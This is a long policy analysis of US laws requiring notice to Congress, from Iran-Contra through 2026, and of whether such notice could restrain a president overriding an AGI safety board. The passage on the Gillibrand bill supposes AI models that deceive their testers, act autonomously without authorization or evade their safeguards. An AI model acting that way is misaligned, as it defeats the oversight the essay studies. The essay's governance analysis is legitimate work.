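On December 24, 1992, less than a month before leaving office, Bush pardoned Weinberger and the five other officials listed in the table as pardoned. In *Text of Bush's Pardon of Weinberger, 5 Others in Iran-Contra Probe*, Bush (1992) noted that investigators had spent more than six years on the affair, and that the last American hostage had since come home and the Cold War had ended. According to an account of the announcement archived by the Federation of American Scientists, he called Weinberger a "true American patriot". Bush wanted to spare him, at 75, a long and costly trial and to honor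 his public service. He also complained of the "criminalization of policy differences".

Walsh replied that the pardons undermined "the principle that no man is above the law" and showed that powerful people with powerful allies could commit serious crimes in office without consequences (*Text of Walsh Response to Bush Pardon*).

Bush understandably wanted to spare an old man a trial, but his complaint about policy differences doesn't fit the charges. Weinberger had opposed the arms sales, and Walsh accused him of lying about what he knew. Senator Dale Bumpers, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992), admired Weinberger for his opposition but said the issue was breaking the law "and then lying to Congress about what transpired".

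Bush also had a personal interest in the case, since the affair involved him. Weinberger's lawyers had indicated that they would call Bush as a witness, and the pardons prevented a trial at which he might have had to testify. Walsh had also learned that month that Bush had failed to hand over a diary containing relevant notes. None of this proves that Bush issued the pardons to protect himself, and Walsh had no proof that Bush had committed a crime.

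The pardons varied in practical effect. McFarlane had been sentenced to two years' probation in March 1989, and that term had ended well before his pardon. George's pardon spared him a sentence of up to ten years, and Weinberger and Clarridge avoided trial.

### Would this deter the next official?

The defendants did suffer. North lost his White House job, Poindexter spent almost five years under indictment, and George went through two trials. McFarlane, Abrams and Fiers had to admit publicly that they had withheld information from Congress. Legal bills and years of uncertainty can frighten an official even if he expects to win. The investigation lasted seven years and cost $35 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Faults Reagan and Bush* (1993).

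But the disgrace was partial and sometimes temporary. At North's sentencing, Gesell told him that notoriety had caused him problems but had also made him wealthy. Walsh believed that Gesell's decision not to send North to prison had contributed to the lighter sentences in later cases and given North little reason to cooperate. Abrams and Poindexter returned to government under President George W. Bush.

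An official weighing the risks could reasonably conclude that he might face a few miserable years but probably not prison, and he might hope for a pardon. The Village Voice's *What the Iran-Contra Report Leaves Out* had doubted that even successful prosecutions would deter anyone, partly because Ronald Reagan might pardon the defendants.

The legal risk was even smaller for an official who only failed to notify Congress. Reagan had ordered that Congress not be told about the Iran arms sales, but Walsh found no credible evidence that he had broken any criminal law. CIA director William Casey, who had carried out the order, was dead. Weinberger faced trial for what he later told investigators, not for failing to report the sales.

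McFarlane, Abrams and Fiers were convicted of the misdemeanor of withholding information from Congress for misleading members who were already asking about the contras. The prosecutions therefore gave officials a reason to answer truthfully when Congress asked a question, but much less reason to volunteer a secret that nobody in Congress suspected. An official who wanted to avoid both prosecution and oversight would do best to keep Congress from asking.

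## How notice has worked since 1991

Since 1991 presidents have usually told somebody in Congress about their most sensitive secret programs. The arguments have mostly been about how few members they told, how late, and whether those members could act on what they heard. Robert Gates, whom President George H. W. Bush nominated to run the CIA in 1991, seemed to take the law's loose deadline seriously; according to the Congressional Research Service, he said he would contemplate resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days. But the worst disputes of the next two decades were about secrets that a few members knew but could not act on.

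### Warrantless surveillance and Rockefeller's letter

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders. The program gathered intelligence and was not covert action, so the Gang of Eight provision did not apply. The administration still briefed only a handful of members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the statute nor the committees' rules provide for such narrow briefings on ordinary intelligence activities, although committee leaders have reportedly accepted them.

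Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. In their 2009 report, they counted about 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007. Only 17 came before the press exposed the program in December 2005.

Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003 and attended a briefing on the program that July. Talking Points Memo reports that he heard a brief description, which he could not discuss with his staff or even with other senators on the committee. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK'd Wiretapping* quotes the letter: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities." Rockefeller added that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", that the briefing had reminded him of a data-mining project led by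 John Poindexter, Reagan's former national security adviser, and that he was keeping a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

The program continued. Rockefeller released the letter two and a half years later, after the press exposed the surveillance. The Washington Times (2005) quoted him as saying that the administration had not met its duty to inform Congress fully. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, called the timing "a bit disingenuous". In a statement published in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, he argued that a senator has real power over the executive branch and should not pretend to be helpless. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, said she had also written a letter but couldn't show it to anyone because it was classified.

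Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have asked to see the president or kept writing letters. But he probably couldn't have gone much further alone, because the administration had told him about the program while denying him nearly everything a senator uses to oppose one. He needed a lawyer to judge whether the surveillance was legal and a technical expert to judge whether it was effective, and he couldn't cut its funding without the votes of colleagues who didn't know it existed.

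### The Justice Department's refusal

In March 2004, the administration used a briefing to seek support against its own lawyers. Bush had to renew the surveillance program every few weeks, and the attorney general had certified each earlier renewal as lawful. This time the Justice Department refused to certify it because its lawyers had concluded that part of the program lacked a sound legal basis.

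On March 10 the White House called the congressional leaders to an emergency meeting. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said they had agreed that the program should continue. Several Democrats at the meeting, including Rockefeller and Pelosi, denied this. The next day Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Bush agreed to change the program only after James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign.

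This episode resembles the override of a safety veto more closely than anything in the Iran-Contra affair does. A body inside the executive branch refused its approval, and the president proceeded anyway after informing congressional leaders. Informing them did not stop him and may have helped him, because Gonzales could cite their supposed agreement and they could not contradict him in public. The resignation threats worked because the officials who made them knew the details, and because their departure in an election year would have been hard to explain.

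### Interrogation, and a program nobody had mentioned

CIA officers began waterboarding the prisoner Abu Zubaydah in August 2002, and the agency briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on its interrogation methods that September. The Senate committee's 2014 study of the program found that the committee's other members first heard about the methods on September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush acknowledged the program in a speech.

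The members who attended the early briefings still disagree with the CIA about what they were told. Pelosi said in 2009 that the briefers had told her they were not using waterboarding, but according to the agency's list of briefings, they had described the methods already in use. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, checked the list against his notebooks and found that three of the four briefings it recorded for him had never happened. The CIA conceded the mistake. A member who can't take notes or bring an aide has little evidence with which to dispute the agency's account later.

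In February 2003, Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected in writing and urged the CIA not to destroy its videotapes of the interrogations. The agency destroyed them in November 2005. After the program became public, both chambers voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, and Bush vetoed the bill in March 2008. Wider disclosure led to a much stronger reaction, but it did not stop the president either.

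At least a few members knew about the surveillance and the interrogations. In June 2009 CIA director Leon Panetta learned of a program that the agency had never reported to Congress. Since 2001 the CIA had been planning, on and off, to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. Panetta canceled the program and told both committees the next day. He reportedly said the CIA had concealed it on Cheney's orders.

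Former officials replied that the program had never gone far enough to require notice, since no team had carried out a mission. They had some basis for saying so, because agencies consider and drop many ideas, and the committees would hardly want to hear about every one. But the law requires notice of significant *anticipated* activities, and a plan to send teams abroad to kill people is significant well before anyone leaves. The argument also depended on a judgment that, for nearly eight years, only the CIA could make. Congress found out because a new director volunteered the information, which the old rules had not forced anyone to give.

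### The case for telling only a few

Defenders of narrow briefings reasonably argue that some operations put agents' lives at risk and that every additional listener could leak. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also say that a member who hears about such an operation can still complain to the president or to congressional leaders, and can use the power over spending to get his way. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" said Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House committee. He said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed.

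The power over spending is hard to use in secret. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its contingency reserve and generally has to ask Congress to refill the reserve each year. Members of the Gang of Eight could press the committees to refuse, but they would first have to tell the committees about the operation. Harman complained in 2006 that members who received these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. If those conditions hold, a member can persuade the president privately but will find it much harder to threaten him.

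Private persuasion seems to have ended one covert action in Iraq. *Time* magazine reported in October 2004 that the administration had planned to help favored candidates secretly in the Iraqi elections of January 2005, and that Pelosi had objected angrily to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. David Ignatius, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, wrote in 2007 that Bush had signed a finding but withdrew it within a week, after Rice came to agree with Pelosi. CIA officers in Baghdad had to ask Iraqi politicians to return money they had already received.

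If this account is right, one member of Congress changed a president's mind after he had formally approved an operation, without a vote, a leak or a lawsuit. This is probably the best evidence that notice can restrain a president even when almost nobody receives it. Pelosi could easily foresee the embarrassment without technical advice, because the United States was publicly promoting Iraqi democracy.

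But the story rests largely on unnamed officials, and Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* in 2005 that the administration had gone ahead anyway, using retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not appropriated. The White House denied covertly helping individual candidates. In these accounts, Pelosi objected and the administration dropped the original plan, but it is unclear whether it abandoned the idea or pursued it through channels Congress wasn't watching, as Oliver North had done with the contras.

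### The 2010 amendments

After these disputes, the House intelligence committee tried to take away the president's power to limit notice to the Gang of Eight. Its 2009 bill would have deleted the provision granting that power and let each committee write its own rules for restricted briefings. On July 8, two weeks after Panetta's disclosure, the Obama administration objected strongly and said the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. The House eventually accepted the Senate's milder version, which became law in 2010.

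The president can still limit a finding to the Gang of Eight, but he must now give them his reasons in writing. Within 180 days, he must either show the finding to every member of the intelligence committees or submit a new statement explaining why access has to stay limited. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law does not limit how many he can submit.

He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. This may be the most useful of the changes, because before 2010 an ordinary member might not have known there was anything to ask about. Now about three dozen people who did not attend the briefing can press their chairman for more information, or notice that the restriction has lasted for years. The president still decides how general the description is, so it might reveal very little.

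Congress also listed factors for the president to consider when deciding whether a new step under an old finding is significant enough to report. They include a serious risk of deaths, large spending, an expansion of existing authority, and likely damage to diplomatic relations if the step became public.

Two Congressional Research Service publications disagree about how long a president can restrict a briefing to the Gang of Eight. The 2023 publication states that after any such briefing he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion". The 2013 publication applies that duty only when he has given no prior notice to anyone, which is what the statute provides. On the 2023 reading, he would have to disclose every restricted finding to the full committees fairly soon, and the 180-day rule would have little effect. On the 2013 reading, he can limit a finding to those eight people indefinitely,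 provided he renews his reasons.

It is hard to tell how well the amendments have worked, because the statements and descriptions are secret. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not say whether the Gang of Eight had ever decided on its own to inform the full committees. The amendments apply only to covert action, so they would not have widened the briefings on warrantless surveillance.

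### Laws with a fixed deadline

Congress gave up its 48-hour deadline for covert action in 1991, but it has since imposed one on the military. Under section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must send the defense committees written notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person or free a captive. Section 395 sets the same deadline for sensitive cyber operations against terrorist groups and foreign countries that the United States is not openly fighting, but it exempts covert action.

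The table, which draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service, compares these deadlines with the other notice rules.

| What the government does | Who must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight if the president restricts access | Before it begins, or "in a timely fashion" if the president gives no prior notice |
| Other significant intelligence activities | The intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days after an agency decides that it should report the activity, under the agencies' own directive |
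| Sensitive military operations | The defense committees | Within 48 hours, in writing |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | The defense committees | Within 48 hours, in writing |
| Sending forces into hostilities | The leaders of both chambers, under the War Powers Resolution | Within 48 hours, with consultation beforehand "in every possible instance" |

Presidents signed the 48-hour laws, which weakens the old claim that secret operations can't work with a fixed deadline. But these deadlines run from the operation, so the military can comply without giving anyone a chance to object. Congress has also sometimes chosen lighter rules. In 2018 it classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which does not need a finding. The negotiators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating whether such operations were covert action.

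A duty to give notice *beforehand* is a harder test of compliance, and presidents have openly ignored two such duties. In December 2013 Congress required the Pentagon to notify several committees at least 30 days before transferring a prisoner out of Guantánamo Bay. On May 31, 2014, the Pentagon sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held in Afghanistan. It began notifying the committees that day.

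The administration argued that waiting 30 days would have endangered Bergdahl's life. Reagan had made a similar argument about the hostages in Lebanon, but in Bergdahl's case the silence ended within days because the exchange was public as soon as it happened.

Congress had forbidden the Pentagon to spend money on a Guantánamo transfer that broke the notice rule. It never imposed a similar ban for covert action generally. In August 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had violated the ban by spending $988,400 on such a transfer. It concluded that the spending also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. The auditors declined to decide whether the notice rule was constitutional, and nobody was prosecuted.

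Making money conditional on notice produced a clear finding of illegality within three months, which is more than anyone obtained in the 1980s. But it didn't stop the transfer, because Pentagon officials controlled both the prisoners and the money and didn't need anyone outside the executive branch to release either.

The other case involved the inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each removal that the law required. Eight sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and remove them again 30 days later.

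Her reasoning makes sense for the eight officials' jobs, but it leaves out the purpose of the 30 days, which was to let Congress hear the president's reasons and respond before an investigator was gone. By the time a court ruled, eight months had passed and it was too late to delay the removals, so a president who expects this result loses little by skipping the notice.

### Venezuela and Iran, 2025 and 2026

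The conflicts of 2025 and 2026 involved both covert action and open military force. The covert action law governs only the first. The Gang of Eight has no formal role under the War Powers Resolution, though presidents often brief its members on both.

In October 2025 Trump took the unusual step of publicly confirming that he had authorized covert CIA operations in Venezuela. Congress should have received a finding for those operations before they started, but it is not publicly known when members received one or what it covered.

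Meanwhile, the military was openly attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. In late October the administration briefed Republican senators on the legal basis for the attacks and left out the Democrats. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, protested. Whatever the law required for that briefing, telling only the president's party excludes the members most likely to object.

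On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Congressional leaders did not hear about the raid beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was not the kind of mission that allowed advance notice, and Trump said Congress tended to leak. The administration treated the raid as an acknowledged operation, so the 1991 law's prior-notice rule did not clearly apply, and the 48-hour laws let officials send written notice afterwards. The War Powers Resolution calls for consultation beforehand "in every possible instance", which leaves the president to decide what is possible.

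*US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that members and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, after the Maduro raid, as they had after American forces attacked Iran in June 2025. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The story relies on two unnamed people, but if they are right, the executive branch responded to suspected leaks by cutting off the committees when they most needed information.

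The administration gave more warning before the larger attack on Iran on February 28, 2026, than before the strikes of June 2025. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees had said nobody told them about the June strikes in advance. Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* reports the White House's account that Rubio called all eight leaders before the February attack and reached seven. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the group had also received a detailed briefing earlier that week about possible military action.

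Even so, the calls did not let Congress decide anything. Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had planned to force a vote the following week on restricting Trump's power to attack Iran, but he attacked first. Johnson's earlier briefing gave the eight leaders a few days in which they could have argued with the president in private, but hardly any of their colleagues had the same information.

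### A ruling 44 days late

The next dispute concerned a deadline for informing the public. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages. In March 2026 the court that supervises the program approved it for another year but objected to some of the methods of searching for Americans' messages.

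The law gave officials 180 days to release the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, so one or the other was due by September 13. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained on October 26 that the administration had released nothing. They demanded a written explanation by November 6. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to obtain the ruling on November 24.

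The administration had given Congress some information about the ruling. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee knew enough to ask for publication by May 15, and Wyden (2026) urged other senators to read a classified letter in which he described the ruling. But senators could not discuss its contents openly while they debated whether to renew Section 702. The public had a government fact sheet, dated eight days after the ruling, which put FBI compliance at 98.9 percent and did not mention the court's objections.

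The fixed deadline at least prevented another argument over what "timely" meant, because the senators could say by how many days it had been missed. But missing the deadline did not stop the surveillance, which could continue until March 2027 under the same unpublished ruling even though Section 702 had expired in June.

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) cites polling in which almost three-quarters of voters said the war with Iran had strongly influenced their choice. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who says Trump's National Security Council fired her, is plainly hostile to the administration. The day after the election, Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war."

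When the new majorities take over in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and, with their committees' support, issue subpoenas. Jim Himes is due to chair the House intelligence committee and has promised "aggressive" oversight, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. But an opposition chairman will not necessarily use every advantage he has. Himes wanted Congress to renew Section 702 before his own party took control, while civil liberties groups wanted it to wait and bargain for a warrant requirement.

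The election does not change the notice laws either. To tighten them, the Democrats would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Voters could punish the president's party for the war in Iran because they could see it, but they still had to wait eight months for the election. They could not have judged the CIA's operations in Venezuela the same way, because they knew little more than that Trump had approved some.

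## Rules and proposals for telling Congress about government AI decisions

No US statute appears to create an AGI safety veto or to say what a president must do to override one. The Board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need an act of Congress. So far Congress has required notice of only a few military decisions about AI, mostly through the annual defense authorization act.

### Waivers for autonomous weapons

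The closest existing duty concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets safeguards for these weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them before the department develops or fields them. The department wrote the directive itself and can waive the review. A waiver is a small-scale override, because an official lets a weapon go ahead without a safety check that would normally apply.

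The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. Bill text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives the secretary of defense 30 days after issuing a waiver to send the notice. The previous year's act already called for annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

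The waiver rule has one advantage over the covert action law. It applies to "any waiver", so officials can't keep one from Congress by deciding that it isn't significant. But its 30-day deadline is long, given that the secretary must report a sensitive military operation within 48 hours. If he waived the review on March 1 and troops used the weapon on March 5, the committees might not hear of the waiver until March 31.

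The rule also depends on a directive that the department can rewrite. The text in AGORA covers "any successor directive", so the department can't avoid notice by renaming its policy, but it could adopt a weaker policy that needs fewer waivers. The current directive is already vague. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", as Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*.

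The 2026 defense act contains a second kind of AI waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not buy or use AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including systems made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, unless the secretary waives the ban in a particular case. The ban is based on who built a system, so it would not block a dangerous American model.

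The part of the act most relevant to AGI is section 1535, which LawAI, a legal research institute, lists among the act's most important AI provisions. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the committee's duties include "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" for the department's adoption of AGI. Writing guardrails is useful, but it gives the committee much less control than the power to stop a training run would.

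Broader rules for national security AI have come from presidents. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to make an annual inventory of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and required their oversight staff to report each year to the heads of their agencies. Patel suggested that Congress create channels for those staff to report directly to its committees. Without such a law, a president can change or withdraw the reporting rules at any time.

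### The Gillibrand bill and the next defense act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a much more thorough set of rules, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on June 2, 2026. The bill, which went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, covers "high-consequence" uses of AI by the Defense Department, including AI that supports lethal targeting, AI in cyber operations that reach beyond the department's own networks, and autonomous weapons.

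Before using such a system in a real mission, the department would need written approval from an official ranked no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The official would have to ensure that the department had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known limits and planned what to do if it failed. The bill also sets five reporting deadlines.

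| What happens | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The department first uses a category of high-consequence AI in a real mission. | The secretary of defense tells the armed services committees. | 15 days before |
| It does so in "extraordinary circumstances". | The secretary tells the same committees and explains the delay. | 48 hours after |
| Someone steals a model, spies on its developer, compromises its supply chain or tampers with its training data. | The contractor tells the department. | 72 hours after discovery |
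| The contractor finds a serious vulnerability, or the model behaves in a "materially concerning" way. | The contractor tells the department. | 7 days after discovery |
| The department receives a contractor's first report, or finds such an incident itself. | The secretary tells the armed services committees. | 7 days after |

Gillibrand's emergency exception is better than the covert action law's because it sets a deadline in hours instead of requiring "timely" notice. But the bill requires notice only for the first use of a category of AI. Once the secretary had told the committees about one targeting system, he could argue that a far more capable successor belonged to the same category and needed no new notice.

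The 15-day rule would also not cover most decisions that an AGI safety body would want to stop. It applies to real military activity and excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment. It usually wouldn't cover a larger training run or permission for a model to do AI research inside the project.

The incident rules would cover more of what happens inside a project. Under them, concerning behavior includes deception, unauthorized autonomous action, and automated research "toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". If a model began evading its safeguards, the secretary would have a week to tell Congress. He would have to include an early assessment of the impact and any steps taken or planned to contain or investigate the incident. But the bill doesn't require him to say that a safety body had objected or that the president had ordered the work to continue. These duties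 apply only to the Defense Department, so a president could also avoid them by putting the project in the Energy Department.

The defense act for fiscal year 2027 may change some of this. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets out part of the subcommittee drafts of the House bill, H.R. 8800. One committee draft includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. If the update loosens that policy, there would be fewer waivers to report to Congress. In the summary of its own bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes letting the Pentagon set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. These are committee proposals, and the final act may differ.

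### Companies tell the executive, the executive tells Congress

Gillibrand's incident rules require a company to tell the executive branch what its model did, and the executive branch to then tell Congress. Suppose a contractor discovers on June 1 that its model has been deceiving its testers. It would have until June 8 to report this to the Pentagon. If it reported on June 8, the secretary would have until June 15 to notify the armed services committees. If the secretary didn't notify them, Congress would still not know about the deception, even though the contractor had met its duty.

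President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed only a duty to report. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, companies had to tell the government if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and had to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to run particular tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Any incident reports that companies send to the Force would go to an official the president appointed and can dismiss. Clayton has a legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. But an order to train an AI model against a safety body's advice probably wouldn't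 count as an intelligence activity, and a president who wanted to keep the order secret could argue that it didn't.

Company reporting would matter less if the government built AGI itself, because the people running the project would already know about its incidents. The important question would be what they were required to tell people outside the executive branch.

### A board with binding power

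Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, engineers would have to persuade the Board at each of several checkpoints with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. The checkpoints come before initial training, before the later training that refines the model, and before the project starts using the model internally. Another comes whenever someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

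If the engineers can't make the case, the project stops there, even if the only reason is that nobody yet knows how to prove such a model safe. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this is likely with very advanced models, and therefore expects pauses. A president who had started the project to beat China to AGI would probably find these pauses hard to accept, and could well challenge the Board's power.

She doesn't discuss what would follow if the president ordered the engineers to go ahead anyway. The order would conflict with the statute that gave the Board its authority, so her design contains no lawful override. But she proposes no penalty for an unlawful override, no rule about whose instructions the engineers should follow, and no duty to tell Congress.

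She also leaves open whether the president could dismiss Board members who voted against him. She suggests choosing members roughly as the government does for two nuclear safety bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates their members and the Senate confirms them. On the second, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party. This process protects the Board when its members are chosen, but a president could still try to replace them later, as Trump did with the inspectors general in 2025.

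The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities, is an example of a safety body that the executive branch can lawfully overrule. The Energy Department has to give the board access and respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a stronger body for AGI, and her nearest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding decisions about reactors.

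Her plan has detailed rules for passing information up within the executive branch. Technical teams would report every quarter or so, each time computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The reports would go to the Board, chosen executive branch officials, and the project's audit and risk teams. For emergencies, she recommends a system modeled on CRITIC, which the government uses for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

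Congress would get its information much more slowly. If the project ran under a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it, and the secretary of defense would send Congress a report on the findings twice a year. Congress might not learn of an override until almost six months after it happened.

### A signature from the president

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, had recently been a legal adviser at the National Security Council when she wrote *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). She would require the president to sign for the risk himself, as he does with a covert action finding, but would not give anyone a veto over him.

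Her proposed statute would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk to life, or whose exposure would foreseeably do serious damage to US relations with other countries. Both tests closely resemble factors Congress added to the covert action law in 2010. Covered tools would include those that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, and those that lead directly to decisions to detain people. Before an agency could use such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". It would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that the tool was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

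The president would then have to notify certain committees "within a short period of time" and keep them informed about failures and significant changes. Deeks's proposal is weaker than the covert action law, which normally requires prior notice. The notice period would start when the president signs, so an agency might already be using the tool when Congress hears about it. Deeks doesn't suggest a number of days. Congress would have to set one, or "short" could be interpreted as loosely as "timely" was in 1986.

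Deeks thinks the requirement would lead officials to debate a tool before asking the president to approve it. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft findings, and she expects a similar group to review AI Determinations. Their review could be valuable even if no member of Congress ever objected, provided the president used the group. Reagan's advisers kept the Iran arms sales from the equivalent reviewers.

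If presidential approval proved too slow, Deeks would accept the signature of a cabinet secretary. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that if Congress can't agree on a full statute, it should at least require reports on national security AI. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Such staff would have helped Senator Rockefeller in 2003, when he tried to judge a surveillance program without a technician or a lawyer.

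*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks still favored a law requiring the president's signature. She thought members of Congress would agree on a procedure more easily than on what AI may be used for. She expected Congress to keep moving in small steps unless a major crisis forced it to do more.

Patel's main objection is that notice laws assume separate, identifiable actions. Covert operations and missile strikes have a beginning, but an AI system that helps run a battlefield may work continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's many outputs are worth reporting. Patel also doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive.

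Her first point is a serious problem for a general law on military AI. It is less of a problem for overrides, because a safety body has refused something specific and somebody has ordered the project to do it anyway, which gives Congress a decision and a date to ask about. Members' lack of expertise would be just as troublesome for overrides, though, since they would need to understand why the safety body refused.

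LawAI has proposed requiring Congress's consent, which goes further than notice. Congress would name certain high-risk government activities as "Protected Use Cases", and the executive branch could not deploy AI in them until Congress approved. This would force members to vote on systems that, if Patel is right, many of them don't understand. Some would be tempted to approve whatever the president asked for.

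### Tightening the covert action law

Patell and Guest propose amending the covert action law to strengthen congressional oversight, though their reason has little to do with safety boards. They worry that if the United States looked likely to get powerful AI first, rival governments might fear for their survival and attack before it did. The United States could reassure them by making it harder for a president to use AI against them on his own, including through covert action.

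One proposal suggests three changes to section 3093. Congress could replace "in a timely fashion" with a fixed period. It could stop the president from renewing his reasons every 180 days to keep a finding from the full intelligence committees. And it could extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

Patell and Guest misstate the present law. They write that the president must notify the intelligence committees no later than 48 hours after approving an operation, and before it starts. But the 48-hour limit in the U.S. Code is for writing up an emergency decision. Notice to Congress is due only "as soon as possible" after approval and before the operation begins. If a president approves an operation a month ahead, Patell and Guest's reading would give Congress nearly the whole month to argue with him. Under the actual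 text, he might claim that the last day was as soon as possible. Since the law is looser than they think, the mistake doesn't damage their case for a deadline.

For the second change, Congress would have to delete only the president's option to renew his reasons, so that every member saw the finding within 180 days. If it deleted the whole 180-day provision, the president would no longer have to revisit the restriction at all.

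Even with all three changes, section 3093 would not cover an ordinary override, because training a model in Nevada is not covert action. The president would have to notify Congress only if he later used the model in a covert operation.

Another of Patell and Guest's proposals might give Congress more information about a secret project. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through special access programs, and the defense secretary can give a program "waived" status, which lets him leave information out of the usual reports to Congress. He shares that information with only four people on each defense and intelligence committee: the chair, the senior minority member, the staff director and a security manager. Patell and Guest expect that new weapons developed with powerful AI might go into these programs, and they would bar waived status for any program derived from AI. They admit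 that this change might alarm rivals, who could take it as a sign that the weapons were coming.

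## Whether notice would restrain the override of an AGI safety veto

No president has overridden an AGI safety board, because none exists. Any claim about how notice would work in that case is an inference from other episodes, chiefly Iran-Contra. The inference is easier to test in pieces. Notice would restrain an override if all of the following were true:

1. Somebody records the decision as an override.
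2. Officials accept that the duty to notify Congress applies to it.
3. Congress hears before the harm is irreversible.
4. The members who hear can understand the safety body's objection.
5. They can do something about it.
6. Officials who stay silent expect to be punished.

If each of these six had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all six would be true only about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The figures are invented, and the six are not really independent, because whether an administration records the override, accepts the duty and gives notice early all dep[end] on whether it means to comply or to hide the override. Still, a law that is fairly good in every respect can fail more often than it works.

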